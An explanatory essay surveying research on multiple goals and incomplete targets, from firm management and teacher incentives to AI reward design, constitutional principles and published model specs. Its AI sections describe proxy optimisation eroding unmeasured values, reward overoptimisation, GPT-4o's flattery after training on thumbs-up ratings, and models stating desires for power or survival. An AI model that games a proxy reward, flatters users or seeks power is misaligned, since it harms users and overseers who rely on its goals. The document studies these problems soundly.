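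Some of their evidence also suggests a remedy. They cite research in which simple formulas that multiply each factor by a weight and add the results gave better results than experts' judgement. They take this as a sign that people are bad at combining different considerations. But a manager who is bad at it can use a formula, as the bakery owner could by adding up the rows of her table. Estimating the effects and choosing the weights would still be difficult.

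### When every manager should pursue every goal

Durand and Munro-Clark (2026), in *Common purpose advantage*, also used a simulation to compare firms in which each manager pursued one objective with firms in which every manager pursued them all. When managers worked separately, it was better for each to have one objective, as Ethiraj and Levinthal would expect. But when managers shared practices, it could be better for all of them to pursue every objective.

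Sharing matters because a firm that makes only small changes can miss larger improvements. A bakery that adjusts one thing at a time may never discover that it would do better with half as many products and a café, but its manager can copy that whole arrangement from a branch that already uses it. Managers who pursue every objective still find it harder to make small improvements, though the larger changes they copy from colleagues can make up for this.

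In a summary for the Strategic Management Society, Durand and Munro-Clark explain what the advantage depends on. The firm must have enough managers, and they must start with different strategies, or they will have little to learn from each other. It must also have fewer than five objectives, because with five or more, managers find it too complicated to compare practices on all of them. Finally, conditions must not change too violently, because sharing makes the branches more alike, and after a severe shock the firm may have nobody left who does things differently.

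The two models' results therefore conflict less than they first seem to. In both, giving each manager one objective works better when managers don't learn from each other, and both imply that asking every manager to pursue eight objectives is a mistake. The models differ on firms with a few objectives and varied branches that copy one another, a possibility that Ethiraj and Levinthal left out. The summary mentions the American retailer Best Buy and the multinational Veolia as companies that seem to have prospered by having managers share objectives. Two successful companies are weak evidence, since others may have done the same and failed.

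### Evidence from French manufacturers

Simulations cannot show whether real firms match their assumptions. Obloj and Sengul (2020), in *What do multiple objectives really mean for performance?*, used unusual data on French manufacturers that covered both each firm's objectives and its performance. Firms tended to do better on a measure, such as costs or margins, when they made it an objective, but worse on it the more other objectives they had. This was true of most objectives, and of both simple and complex organisations.

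The results support the idea that adding goals makes performance worse. They are roughly what one would expect if managers can make trade-offs but don't do it very well. They don't support Jensen's prediction that managers with several goals will be unable to make reasoned decisions, since setting an objective still seems to help. They also don't resemble the frozen firm in Ethiraj and Levinthal's simulation.

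They also don't show that a firm should have only one goal, because a firm can score lower on each measure and still have a higher total. Suppose a firm gains 10 points on a measure by making it a goal, but loses 2 of those points for each other goal it has. With one goal, it gains 10 points. With two it gains 8 on each, or 16 in total, and with three it gains 6 on each, or 18. With a fourth, the total falls back to 16. The best number of goals depends on the size of the two effects and on how much the firm cares about each measure.

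These are observational data, so the objectives may not have caused the differences. A struggling firm might add objectives because many things are going wrong, which would make long lists look harmful. Firms might also choose objectives they already expect to meet, which would make setting them look more useful than it is.

Obloj and Sengul also found a possible benefit of multiple goals. When a firm pursues two goals together, such as efficiency and quality, its performance on one tracks its performance on the other more closely than when it pursues them separately. In *When Firms Pursue Multiple Goals, Organization Design Is Crucial*, Sengul suggests that having both goals encourages firms to look for changes that serve both, such as a process that improves quality without reducing efficiency. This is plausible, but a closer link between the two can also mean that both get worse at the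 same time.

How much extra goals harm a firm also depends on how it is organised. Sengul reports less harm in firms whose staff often coordinate face to face and in those that link pay to performance, and more harm in firms that rely on information technology for coordination. The face-to-face finding fits Durand and Munro-Clark's claim that managers can cope with several objectives if they learn from each other, though people may meet often without copying each other's practices. A proper test of their model would also need to record which manager pursued which objective, because two firms with the same four goals may have divided them among managers differently.

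## What is lost when a broad goal is replaced by a measurable one?

The French manufacturers' objectives included costs and margins, which accountants can measure. People and organisations also care about things that are much harder to measure, such as whether pupils become curious or customers trust a firm. Anyone who wants a goal that others can check may be tempted to leave these things out and hope they turn out well anyway.

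In *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Holmstrom and Milgrom explained why employers often don't tie pay to measured performance. One of their examples was a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Supporters thought this would make teachers work harder. Opponents thought teachers would neglect creative thinking and communication, which the tests don't cover. In Holmstrom and Milgrom's model, paying for test scores can have both effects.

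A teacher might divide her time between basic skills, which a test measures, and reasoning, which it doesn't. The model assumes that she enjoys working up to a point, so she will put some effort into both even without a bonus. It also assumes that spending more time on one makes time spent on the other more of a burden.

Suppose that without a bonus a teacher spends 20 hours a week on basic skills and 20 on reasoning. The school then offers her $5 for each hour's worth of progress in basic skills, and she moves to 24 hours on basic skills and 18 on reasoning. She now works two more hours in total, as the supporters predicted, but two fewer on reasoning, as the opponents predicted. If an hour of either is worth $10 to the school, it gains $40 from the added work on basic skills and loses $20 from the reduced work on reasoning. If an hour of reasoning is worth $30 instead, the school loses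 $60, which is more than the $40 it gains.

Holmstrom and Milgrom derive a formula for the best bonus, counting both the burden on the teacher and the benefit to the school. In this example, the teacher gives up one hour of teaching reasoning for every two she adds to basic skills. If the test is accurate, the best bonus therefore equals the value of an hour on basic skills minus half the value of an hour on reasoning.

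| Value of an hour on reasoning | Best bonus for an hour on basic skills (worth $10) |
|---|---|
| $0 | $10 |
| $10 | $5 |
| $20 | $0 |
| $30 | −$5 |

In the last row, the school would ideally fine the teacher for good scores, but she could easily avoid the fine by producing worse ones, so in practice the best bonus is zero. The third row is more surprising because the school should pay her a fixed salary even though the test is perfectly accurate, she responds strongly to money and basic skills are valuable.

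If test scores also depend on luck and the teacher dislikes risk, any bonus should be smaller still. The bonus should be larger if spending time on one task leads her to spend more time on the other. For example, if she added an hour on reasoning for every two extra hours on basic skills, and both were worth $10 an hour, the best bonus would rise to $15.

The same reasoning may explain why home renovation contracts seldom include a bonus for finishing on time, although delays are common. A homeowner can't easily measure courtesy or attention to detail, and a builder who hurries will provide less of both. Commercial construction is more standardised, so buyers can monitor its quality, and their contracts often reward punctuality.

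Weak incentives work best when an important task that is hard to measure competes for time with one that is easy to measure. They also require people who will do decent work without a bonus, because an employer gains little from paying a fixed wage to staff who do nothing unless paid by results.

Holmstrom and Milgrom suggest some ways around the problem. If basic skills and reasoning can be taught separately, a school could have one teacher teach basic skills, with a bonus, and another teach reasoning, on a fixed salary. A company can also make someone bear the long-term consequences of her work. Franchisees of chains such as McDonald's kept at least 90 per cent of their sales, whereas managers of company-owned restaurants typically got no bonus for sales or profit. A franchisee can safely have a strong incentive to sell because she also loses money if she lets the business run down.

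### A test in Chinese factories

Early tests of this theory gave mixed results, perhaps because the workers usually knew that somebody could see the quality of their work. In *Testing the Theory of Multitasking*, Hong, Hossain and colleagues (2015) avoided this problem by inspecting quality in secret. They studied 126 workers at five firms in Fujian, China, who did jobs such as packing clocks and assembling alarms. Managers recorded how much each worker produced but inspected no more than 5 per cent of the items and kept no record of who had made each one.

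In one round of the experiment, usually a day, each worker could earn a bonus for hourly output above a target. The bonus came to about 40 per cent of base pay. In another round, she received only a letter encouraging her to work hard. Inspectors checked everything the workers made, either out of the workers' sight or after they had gone home.

Output was 16 per cent higher with the bonus than with the letter alone, but the defect rate was also higher, by an estimated 72 per cent. The plain averages show a smaller increase in defects, from 1.2 to 1.6 per cent of the mistakes workers could have made. The 72 per cent estimate compares each worker with herself, but it measures proportional changes, so it gives a lot of weight to people who normally make almost no mistakes.

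The workers' greater speed doesn't fully explain this. The letter raised output by about 9 per cent over its normal level, but the researchers found no significant change in defects when they compared each worker with herself.

Even after subtracting defects, the workers produced more with the bonus. If each item offers one chance to make a mistake, then for every 100 items and 1.2 defects they produced without the bonus, they would produce about 116 items and 1.9 defects with it. The firm would be worse off only if a defect did well over 20 times as much harm as an item does good, which is unlikely for a wall clock but possible for a burglar alarm. This leaves out the cost of the bonus, which raised pay by a larger percentage than it raised output.

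The fall in quality was also limited to workers who normally earned a fixed hourly wage. Their output rose by 29 per cent and their defect rate by an estimated 97 per cent. Workers who already earned a set amount per item increased their output by less than 4 per cent, and their defect rate did not change significantly. Hong and colleagues suggest that these workers may already have been producing about as much as they could.

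The loss of quality seems to depend a great deal on whether anyone is watching. An earlier experiment in one of the same factories found no loss of quality on tasks where managers could observe it. Hong and colleagues also describe a study in which an economics journal paid academic reviewers to meet a deadline. The reviewers worked faster, and their recommendations to the editor, who knew who they were, were no worse. Their reports to the papers' authors, who didn't know who they were, became slightly shorter.

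Teachers have not always responded to test-based pay as its opponents feared. Hong and colleagues cite experiments in Kenya and India in which performance pay improved the results it rewarded without harming the other outcomes that researchers measured. An employer may therefore be able to reward one part of a job and only monitor the rest.

### Why an incomplete target can do harm

Most workers care at least a little about quality, even when nobody pays them for it, but an AI system might care only about the target its designers gave it. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines what happens when such a system pursues a target that omits some of what people value.

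Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of people's engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, and the site's true value is the sum of its scores on all four. The four compete for users' attention and screen space, which the example represents by capping the sum of the squared scores at 100. Raising a score from 1 to 2 uses 3 of the 100 units, and raising it from 7 to 8 uses 15.

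Well-being is extremely hard to measure and revenue is easy, so the designers tell the system to maximise only revenue plus engagement quality. The table shows one path the system might take, using made-up scores that stay within the limit.

| Stage | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Target | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Middle | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
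| Late | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| End | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

At first the target and the true value rise together, because the system moves resources from what the site has plenty of to what it lacks. After the middle stage, the target keeps rising while the true value falls. In the last step, the system removes what is left of diversity and well-being to raise its target by 0.1.

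The general model has L attributes, where L can be any number, and a target (or proxy) that includes only some of them. It assumes that increasing any attribute improves the outcome but uses more of a limited resource. The system keeps raising its score on the target until it gets as close as possible to the maximum, or indefinitely if there is no maximum. Beyond this, the results don't depend on how the system works.

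Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell first prove that if the system settles into a stable state, every attribute the target omits will be at its lowest possible level. If one of them were higher, the system could reduce it slightly and use the freed resources to increase an attribute the target includes. That would raise the target's value, so the value could not already have been at its maximum.

Leaving things out of a target isn't always harmful. At the market prices in the first section, bread gave the price-list agent the most value per coin, so a target that named only bread would have served it as well as the full list. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell need two more conditions to prove that harm is inevitable.

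One condition is that, for any level of value, the feasible states of the world with at least that much value form a closed and bounded (compact) set. Roughly, changing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or worse than that level. This tends to be true when each additional unit of an attribute adds less value relative to the resources it uses. The other condition is that at least one attribute left out of the target can fall far enough. If both hold, optimising the target eventually pushes true value below any given level.

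The proof begins by choosing a level of value, however low, and calling the feasible states that reach it acceptable. These states form a compact set, so one of them has the highest target score. Reducing an omitted attribute further from that state, and using the freed resources to increase a named one, produces a state with a higher target score than any acceptable state. Since the system keeps improving its target score, it eventually exceeds the score of every acceptable state, and from then on the true value must be below the chosen level.

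The philosopher Sven Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that this result is both too weak and too strong. It is too weak because real attributes may not be able to fall far enough to leave people worse off. In one example, people value happiness and beauty equally, and a system maximises happiness alone until it reaches about 4.25, with no beauty left. If they started with 3 of each, their total falls from 6 to about 4.25. If they started with 2 of each, it rises slightly from 4. The result is too strong because its conditions exclude any view on which there is a limit to how bad things can get, although a poor target could clearly do harm there too.

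Neth proposes assuming instead that the best attainable state contains more than the minimum of at least one thing the target omits. Maximising the target reduces everything it omits to the minimum, so the outcome must fall short of the best. This conclusion is weaker than unlimited harm but easier to apply to real cases, though it still doesn't indicate how soon the damage begins. Neth notes that Gao and colleagues (2023) observed a similar rise and fall when they trained AI systems to maximise a simplified measure of reward.

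The harm in these models comes from what the target omits, not from its clarity. A target that included all four of the website's attributes would be just as clear, but the theorem would not apply to it. The designers left out well-being because they didn't know how to measure it.

### Changing the target

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell offer two remedies. The first is to forbid the system to affect anything the target omits, so that any improvement in the target is a real improvement. But the website in the example has no spare resources, so a system that couldn't affect diversity or well-being could do nothing useful. It is also difficult to tell the system what to leave alone, because nobody has managed to list everything the target omits.

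Alternatively, people can keep changing the target. At each stage, they target the attributes where added resources would create the most value. At the start, these are revenue and engagement quality, so the designers' original target is good. By the middle stage, all four attributes are equally worth improving, and the designers should stop the system. For this to work, the system must not waste resources, change the world faster than people can respond, or prevent them from changing its target.

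Combining the remedies works better still. Suppose the designers first name only revenue and diversity and hold the other two fixed. The system moves both to 5, and the true value rises from 16 to 18. They then name engagement and well-being, which also move to 5, and the true value reaches its maximum of 20. The bakery owner in the last section also pursued her goals in turn, but she kept undoing her earlier gains because she didn't protect them.

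A simple target can therefore serve a broad set of values if somebody keeps revising it. But that person has to be able to tell how much well-being the community has, which may be what nobody could measure to begin with. The method is more promising for things people can recognise but can't easily define.

### Adopting the measure as a value

Revising a target also requires somebody who still cares about what it omits. *Value Capture* (Nguyen, 2024) describes how people can stop caring. In value capture, a person or group starts with values that are rich, subtle or still developing. An institution or technology presents them with a simpler version of those values, often a number. They adopt it unchanged, and it comes to dominate their decisions.

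John and Shelley, friends of one of Nguyen's relatives, wore Fitbits to count their steps on a holiday in Europe. They refused to go to the opera because it didn't involve enough walking, and cancelled dinners when they hadn't reached their daily step goal. Nguyen doubts that they ever decided steps were more important than art or friendship.

Using a Fitbit doesn't have to lead to value capture. Someone who wants to feel healthier can set a daily step target, ask herself after a few months whether she does feel healthier, and change the target if she doesn't. She is then doing what Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. But she may forget to ask. She may even keep saying she values her health while judging every day by its step count, which Nguyen calls application capture.

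Nguyen's main evidence comes from a study of American law schools by the sociologists Wendy Espeland and Michael Sauder. Before the magazine *US News & World Report* began ranking the schools, some concentrated on research, others on corporate law or on helping the local community. Applicants had to think about which kind of school they wanted. The rankings depend mostly on new students' grades and test scores and on how many graduates find jobs. According to Espeland and Sauder, most schools gave up their distinctive missions to improve their rank.

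The schools may have kept their old values and responded to incentives, since a lower rank meant fewer donations and applicants. The students are a better example of value capture, because most of them seemed to care about the rankings for their own sake. But employers care about the rankings too, so a student who only wanted a good job might make the same choice. Interviews and online discussions can help distinguish these motives, though they can't show how common value capture is.

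People who adopt a metric gain a clear purpose, feedback on their progress and an easy way to justify themselves to others. According to Nguyen, the drawback is a poor fit between their values and their lives. He thinks the benefits can outweigh this drawback, but that people tend to notice the benefits more. When he took up rock climbing, he tried to work his way up the standard difficulty scale and was miserable. He started enjoying himself after he began looking for elegant climbs that he could do with control. A person who fully adopts the standard scale has no reason to make that change.

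A better metric may not solve the problem, because institutions need measures that work for people who know little about each other's circumstances. Nguyen takes an example from the historian Theodore Porter, in which the English once measured land in hides, the amount needed to support a family. A hide was smaller where the land was fertile, so hides were a good guide to the land's value, but only local people could judge their size. A distant official can administer acres much more easily, although ten acres might support a family in one place but not in another.

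The loss seems to depend on who needs to understand the goal. One of Nguyen's own rules is to exercise until he gets a pleasant, warm, cheerful feeling. He can tell when he has succeeded, so the goal is clear to him, but no large institution could use it. Much of what Nguyen objects to comes from making goals legible to strangers, and people can often understand their own goals without that loss.

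The best reply to Nguyen is that strangers sometimes need to understand each other's goals. Countries can't share out cuts in carbon emissions without an agreed way to count them. Measures also help people hold the powerful to account. Anyone with a measuring chain can check an acre, but an official who decides how much land counts as a hide can favour his friends, and outsiders will struggle to prove it. Similarly, a school that judges its own success by how curious its pupils are can always claim to be doing well.

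Nguyen accepts much of this, at least for coordination. He thinks precise shared targets are worth having for carbon emissions and vaccination. He also took part in a campaign to protect humanities departments at his university. The group settled on targets of 5 per cent more posts and a 20 per cent increase in the representation of people of color. He would have liked to include creativity, but the group had no way of tracking it. Nobody imposed these targets, so he uses a different term, value swamping, for cases where such targets take over the values of the people who helped to set them.

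Nguyen's answer is "value federalism", modeled on the division of laws between national and local governments. People would set some values at a large scale and leave others, such as what they want from exercise or music, to small groups and individuals. This arrangement handles coordination better than accountability. Parents and taxpayers have good reasons to check on a school, even though education is one of the areas where he most wants room for different interpretations.

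Neth agrees that metrics distort people's values but points out that this doesn't make metrics bad overall, since a rough measure may be better than a value too complicated to use. Some philosophers hope to improve metrics by designing them around the values of the people they affect. Ohnesorge argues in *We Should not Align Quantitative Measures with Stakeholder Values* that these philosophers haven't shown that successful measurement leaves enough freedom to do this. If it doesn't, consulting more people about a ranking won't necessarily make it fit their values.

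Nguyen developed his ideas further in *The Score*, a book published in January 2026. According to *A Philosopher’s Case for Living Playfully Without Keeping Score* (Rothfeld, 2026), the book's central puzzle is that scores encourage invention in games but tend to stifle people in institutions. This may be partly because a game's goal is temporary. A chess player can care only about checkmate for an hour and then return to her other values, whereas a student's grades affect her for years. In *Objectivity Laundering*, a piece drawn from the book, Nguyen also argues that metrics look so objective that people don't notice someone has chosen what to value.

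The University of Utah, where Nguyen teaches, applies the book's argument to AI systems that learn from institutional data. For instance, a program that predicts student success, measured by graduation, doesn't measure whether students became more curious or creative. If a university used those predictions to decide which courses to keep, it could cut the ones that made students curious, and its data would not show the loss.

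## Do AI systems behave better with one short rule or with many principles?

Developers of AI systems have to decide how much of what people value to include in a system's goal, both when they design the reward used to train the system and when they write down how it should behave. A short goal may leave out something important, but if developers choose a longer one, they have to specify what should happen when its parts conflict.

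### One number or several

In *Reward Is Enough* (2021), David Silver and colleagues proposed that all the abilities we associate with intelligence could come from maximising a single reward. In one of their examples, a kitchen robot might maximise how healthily its user eats or how much the user praises it. Peter Vamplew and colleagues replied in *Scalar reward is not enough* that these aims can conflict. A robot that serves cake every night may get a lot of praise without improving its user's diet.

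Silver and colleagues argue that a single number can combine several objectives, each with its own weight. But some compromises never have the highest weighted sum, whatever the weights.

| Dinner | Health | Enjoyment |
|---|---|---|
| Salad | 9 | 1 |
| Cake | 1 | 9 |
| Stew | 4 | 4 |

A user who wants dinner to be both tolerably healthy and tolerably enjoyable would choose the stew. But with equal weights on health and enjoyment, the salad and the cake each average 5, while the stew averages 4. Giving more weight to health raises the salad's score, giving more to enjoyment raises the cake's, and the stew's stays at 4, so no weighting selects it.

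This limit applies to weighted sums but not to every single-number reward. The designers could reward the robot for the lower of its two scores, and stew would win 4 to 1. But this creates a different problem, because reinforcement learning adds up rewards over time. Salad one night and cake the next would give the user 10 points for health and 10 for enjoyment, compared with 8 and 8 for two nights of stew. A robot rewarded each night for the lower score would still make stew both nights. The designers would have to score several days together to get the better result.

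A weighted sum also has trouble enforcing a minimum that the agent must never trade away. If a delivery robot earns one point for each parcel and loses 1,000 points for each person it injures, it will injure someone to deliver more than 1,000 extra parcels. A bigger penalty only raises that number. Someone who considers parcels only when safety is equal has a lexicographic ordering, named after the way dictionaries compare the second letters of words only when the first letters match. Vamplew and colleagues point out that no single number can represent such an ordering. This is true if safety can vary by arbitrarily small amounts, because enough parcels will then outweigh a small enough loss of safety, however large the weight on safety.

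In practice, designers can often avoid this problem by capping the less important goal. If the robot could deliver at most 500 parcels, a penalty of 1,000 would stop it from knowingly injuring anyone. *Beyond Outcome Rewards* (2026) uses a cap to train AI systems that search for information before they answer. They earn up to 1 point for the answer and up to 0.25 for progress in finding evidence, so a completely right answer always scores higher than a completely wrong one. When answers are partly right, though, a worse one can still score higher than a better one. An answer worth 0.6 with all the evidence gets 0.85, while an answer worth 0.8 with none gets only 0.8.

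The capped delivery robot would still risk injuring people. A 1 per cent chance of injuring someone lowers its expected score by 10 points, so it would accept that chance to deliver 11 more parcels. A strict priority for safety would prevent this, but every trip carries some risk, so a robot with that priority would never leave the depot. Most people would probably prefer a limit, such as at most one injury per million trips, and as many deliveries as possible within it. That goal has two parts and fits in one sentence, and anyone can check it from records that count injuries separately from parcels.

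Keeping separate scores has other advantages. A total of 400 points could mean 400 parcels and no injuries, or 1,400 parcels and one injury, and an inspector who sees only the total can't tell which. Vamplew and colleagues add that an agent that learns about each objective separately can adapt almost immediately when its priorities change, while an agent that has seen only the total has no basis for adapting. Separate scores let people postpone or change their decision about trade-offs, but they can't avoid it, because the agent eventually has to choose one action over another.

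Vamplew and colleagues also argue from biology. Evolution selects for reproductive success alone, yet it has produced animals with many drives, including hunger, thirst and the desire for company. They argue that a single reward couldn't combine pain, which needs an immediate response, with hunger, which can wait for hours. This doesn't follow, since one number could fall sharply with pain and slowly with hunger. Their example is better evidence that selecting for one thing can produce an agent that cares about many things.

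### One principle or many

Nobody knows how to score a helpful, honest conversation by counting something, as one might count parcels. Developers of language models can instead describe good behaviour in words and have another model turn the words into a reward. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, calls its version Constitutional AI. One model writes two answers to a question, and a second model uses a written principle to pick the better one. The developers use many such choices to train a preference model, which gives any answer a score that serves as the reward. Even a long list of principles therefore ends up as a single number, and the preference model, which people can't simply read, determines how much each principle counts against the others.

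*Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI* (Kundu, Bai and colleagues, 2023) tested how much it matters to list specific principles. The researchers wanted to discourage models from expressing a desire for power, survival or self-replication, from favouring risks and from insisting on an identity of their own. They wrote four principles about each of these five traits for one preference model, and gave another only general guidance that amounted to "do what's best for humanity".

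The researchers then gave both preference models multiple-choice questions, including one about whether the model ought to shape the political and economic world to serve its goals. The model with the general principle was slightly worse at favouring the harmless answers than the one with specific principles. It was better at detecting ordinary harmful content than a preference model trained on people's judgements of helpfulness and harm.

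The researchers also used the general preference model to train an assistant. In comparisons, people found it almost as helpful and harmless as an assistant trained on principles about specific harms, and it was less likely to say that it wanted power. These results came from models with 175 billion parameters. Smaller models were worse at applying the general principle.

The specific principles had an advantage in the main test because the researchers had written them for the traits they were testing or for closely related ones. A general principle should be most useful for problems nobody has anticipated. The tests also measured what models said about power, which may be a poor guide to what they would do with it. Both points limit how much developers of today's AI agents can conclude from a 2023 experiment with chatbots.

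The general principle is short but unclear. Two people can agree that a model should do what's best for humanity and disagree about whether it should help someone write propaganda for a just war. Kundu and colleagues acknowledge that a short constitution leaves important moral questions to an opaque AI model. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026), a legal analysis, warns that the model will fill in the meaning of "good for humanity" from its training data, which may favour the most common perspectives in it, and that developers may find this hard to detect before release.

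The longer list was easier to check because each principle concerned a recognisable kind of statement, but it covered only five traits. The single principle covered almost everything people care about but specified very little of it. So the number of principles is a poor guide to how legible or broad a goal is.

### Rules and judgement

Anthropic and OpenAI now publish long documents about how their models should behave. Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (2026) says developers can guide a model by giving it clear rules or by trying to give it good judgement and sound values. Anthropic says rules make a model's behaviour easier to predict and violations easier to spot. It adds that rules don't depend on the good sense of whoever follows them, and that they make a model harder to manipulate.

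The case for judgement is that rules can't anticipate everything. In a statement quoted by Fortune (2026), an Anthropic spokesperson said that models facing novel situations must "generalize and apply broad principles rather than mechanically follow specific rules". The constitution therefore explains why Claude should behave in certain ways, whereas Anthropic's earlier list included principles such as choosing the least racist or sexist response. Staw and Boettger found a small example of this in students, who proofread better when told only to do their best. The argument holds only if the model can recognise good work, as those students could, and is motivated to use that ability.

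Many parts of Anthropic's constitution for Claude are broad principles that require judgement, but the document also ranks priorities, gives examples and sets some hard constraints, according to the University of Oxford's *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*.

OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains why the company wants more than a short list of goals. In mathematics, a clever enough model can often work out what to do without detailed rules, because there is an objective test of success. But a model can't work out from intelligence alone which trade-offs to make between values. If its only rule were "be helpful and safe", people would have no way to debate which requests it should refuse, and the model would make all those decisions itself. OpenAI also rejects something close to the principle that Kundu and colleagues tested.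 It describes benefiting humanity as the company's own goal and does not want its models to pursue that goal autonomously.

OpenAI's Model Spec has a "chain of command", which gives every rule and instruction a level of authority. Neither users nor developers can override the few hard rules at the top, such as those against helping to cause a catastrophe. Most of the other rules are defaults. A hard rule forbids the model from helping a user make a bomb, but the model can usually insult a user who asks it to for fun, because her request has more authority than the policy against abuse. Some defaults are harder to change than others. A model can pick up a user's preferred tone from context, but it should abandon objectivity only if someone explicitly asks.

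The chain of command works like the strict ordering of safety over parcels, except that it mostly ranks rules and the people who give instructions. A model can use it to decide whether to follow a user or a hard rule, but it helps less when two defaults at the same level conflict, such as being honest and being warm.

Some rules have become unnecessary as models have improved. OpenAI used to advise its models to show their work on difficult calculations before answering, but newer models learn to do this in training. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) record that in August the company removed outdated guidance for models that didn't reason before answering.

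In October, OpenAI reorganised its whole Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, minimising harm, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* gives a reason much like Anthropic's: models need good judgement in situations their instructions don't address. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that the company dropped most of its style rules and kept most others as defaults.

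The change may be smaller than it sounds. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, compared the two versions and found the chain of command essentially unchanged. It now belongs to the section on faithfulness to human intent, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Mowshowitz thinks the five values are still rules about how to act, in contrast to the emphasis on character in Claude's constitution. Users can now override the rule about controlling the side effects of a model's actions, although Mowshowitz cites an AI model's opinion that this makes no practical difference.

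The two companies also write for different readers. OpenAI says its Spec is mainly for people, who should be able to predict what a model will do and point to the relevant text when it surprises them. Anthropic writes primarily for Claude, but also wants outsiders to be able to tell which behaviour it intended. A document could work for one reader and fail the other, much as Nguyen's rule of exercising until he feels warm and cheerful is clear to him but useless to an institution.

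A clear document also doesn't guarantee that the model will follow it. In April 2025, an OpenAI update made GPT-4o flatter users and agree with them too readily, though the Model Spec already discouraged this. *SpecEval* (2025) quotes OpenAI's explanation, which was partly that the company had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI had written down a broad goal and then partly trained the model on a narrower one, which is how the kind of incomplete target Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell describe can do harm. OpenAI and Anthropic both acknowledge that their models may not behave as their documents describe.

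### When principles conflict

A list of good principles can look complete until two of them conflict. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) looked for such conflicts. They started with 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations, and drew 150,000 random pairs. They then had language models write requests that would force a choice between the two values in each pair. In one request, a user about to address a company's board wants a paragraph promising, without caveats, that moving to the cloud will halve the company's IT costs.

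The researchers gave the requests to twelve models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI. Another model scored each answer from 0 (strongly opposed a value) to 6 (strongly favoured it). At least two models differed significantly in more than 220,000 of about 300,000 scenarios, and most of the models disagreed widely in more than 70,000. Claude models tended to prioritise ethical responsibility, while Google's Gemini tended to prioritise emotional depth and the OpenAI and xAI models tended to prioritise efficiency.

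These figures don't show how often models disagree in ordinary use, because the researchers designed the requests to cause conflict. Models from different companies also have different instructions, so some disagreement is expected. Disagreement between models also doesn't show that any one of them is inconsistent, since two models can each have settled priorities and still disagree.

A comparison of five OpenAI models is more informative, because OpenAI wants all of them to follow the same Spec. Claude 4 Sonnet, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 judged whether the answers complied. Because o3 was also one of the five models compared, it judged its own answers, though a majority of the three judges decided each case.

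In a random sample of scenarios, all five models passed 76 per cent of the time and all five failed 1.1 per cent of the time. In scenarios where the models disagreed strongly, all five passed only 18 per cent of the time and all five failed 5.1 per cent of the time. The rise in complete failures is surprising, because when five models try very different answers, at least one ought to be acceptable. Zhang and colleagues therefore suspect that the Spec contradicts itself in these cases. For example, models should assume that users have good intentions and also avoid giving dangerous information, but they may be unable to do both when a researcher asks about a risky subject.

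Hard cases could produce the same pattern without any contradiction, just as students can give different wrong answers to a difficult exam question that has a right answer. Even where the models disagreed most, at least one usually gave an acceptable answer.

The three judges also often disagreed about whether an answer complied with the Spec. Any two agreed on 68 to 77 per cent of answers, and agreement among all three was 0.42 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change, and the model provided one. o3 rated the answer compliant because the curriculum contained nothing false. Claude 4 Sonnet rated it a violation of the Spec's requirement of factual accuracy because it left out two well-established theories. Both judges had the Spec's full text, so publishing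 a goal isn't enough to let a third party check whether a model has met it.

Sometimes the Spec allowed too wide a range of responses. When a user asked how to build tools for self-defence, all the OpenAI models refused to explain how to make a gun. Some also suggested safer ways for the user to protect herself, while others only refused, but the judges passed them all.

The study did not include a model with a single short rule, so it can't show that fewer principles would work better. A rule like "Do what's best for humanity" doesn't contradict itself, but it doesn't settle what to do about the home-school curriculum. The study does show why broad goals take so much work to specify. Five values form ten pairs that can conflict, while 3,307 values form about 5.5 million, and the researchers sampled fewer than 3 per cent of those.

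Ranking OpenAI's five values in strict order would settle all ten conflicts between them in one line. But a model that always put minimising harm first would do nothing useful, like the robot that never leaves the depot, and ranking harm last would make the model dangerous. A developer can instead explain how to handle particular conflicts, as OpenAI does for honesty and warmth by telling its models to be polite but not to tell white lies. Examples of such conflicts are most useful when the right answer isn't obvious, but Mowshowitz complains that many of the new ones in the October Spec have answers that nobody would dispute.

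## Is a coherent agent easier to read than an incoherent one?

The judges who checked OpenAI's models had the full Model Spec, but observers often have to work out an agent's goal from its behaviour. An agent's mistakes can reveal more about its goal than its good decisions do, if the observer understands why the agent makes them. So a coherent agent, meaning one whose choices are all consistent with maximising a single utility function, is not necessarily easier to read than one that dithers, gives in to temptation or misjudges the odds.

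Researchers call this kind of inference inverse reinforcement learning, a problem that Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000. The observer watches an agent, called the demonstrator, and infers its reward function from its behaviour, whereas in ordinary reinforcement learning an agent learns how to behave from a reward function. The observer usually also knows what else the demonstrator could have done and what each action was likely to lead to.

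Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe what they believe is the largest published application of inverse reinforcement learning. Barnes and colleagues used 110 million Google Maps trips to infer how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. Routes recommended using these inferred preferences scored 16 to 24 per cent better on the researchers' measure of quality.

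It is difficult to infer an agent's goals from its behaviour because many reward functions fit the same behaviour. If every action earns zero, no action is better than another, so a reward function of all zeros fits anything an agent does. Doubling every reward doesn't change which actions are best, just as with utilities. A commuter who walks past a café on her way to work may get nothing from passing it, or she may get 10 points for reaching it and lose 10 for leaving. If she cares equally about earlier and later rewards and always has to leave eventually, the points cancel out and she takes the same route.

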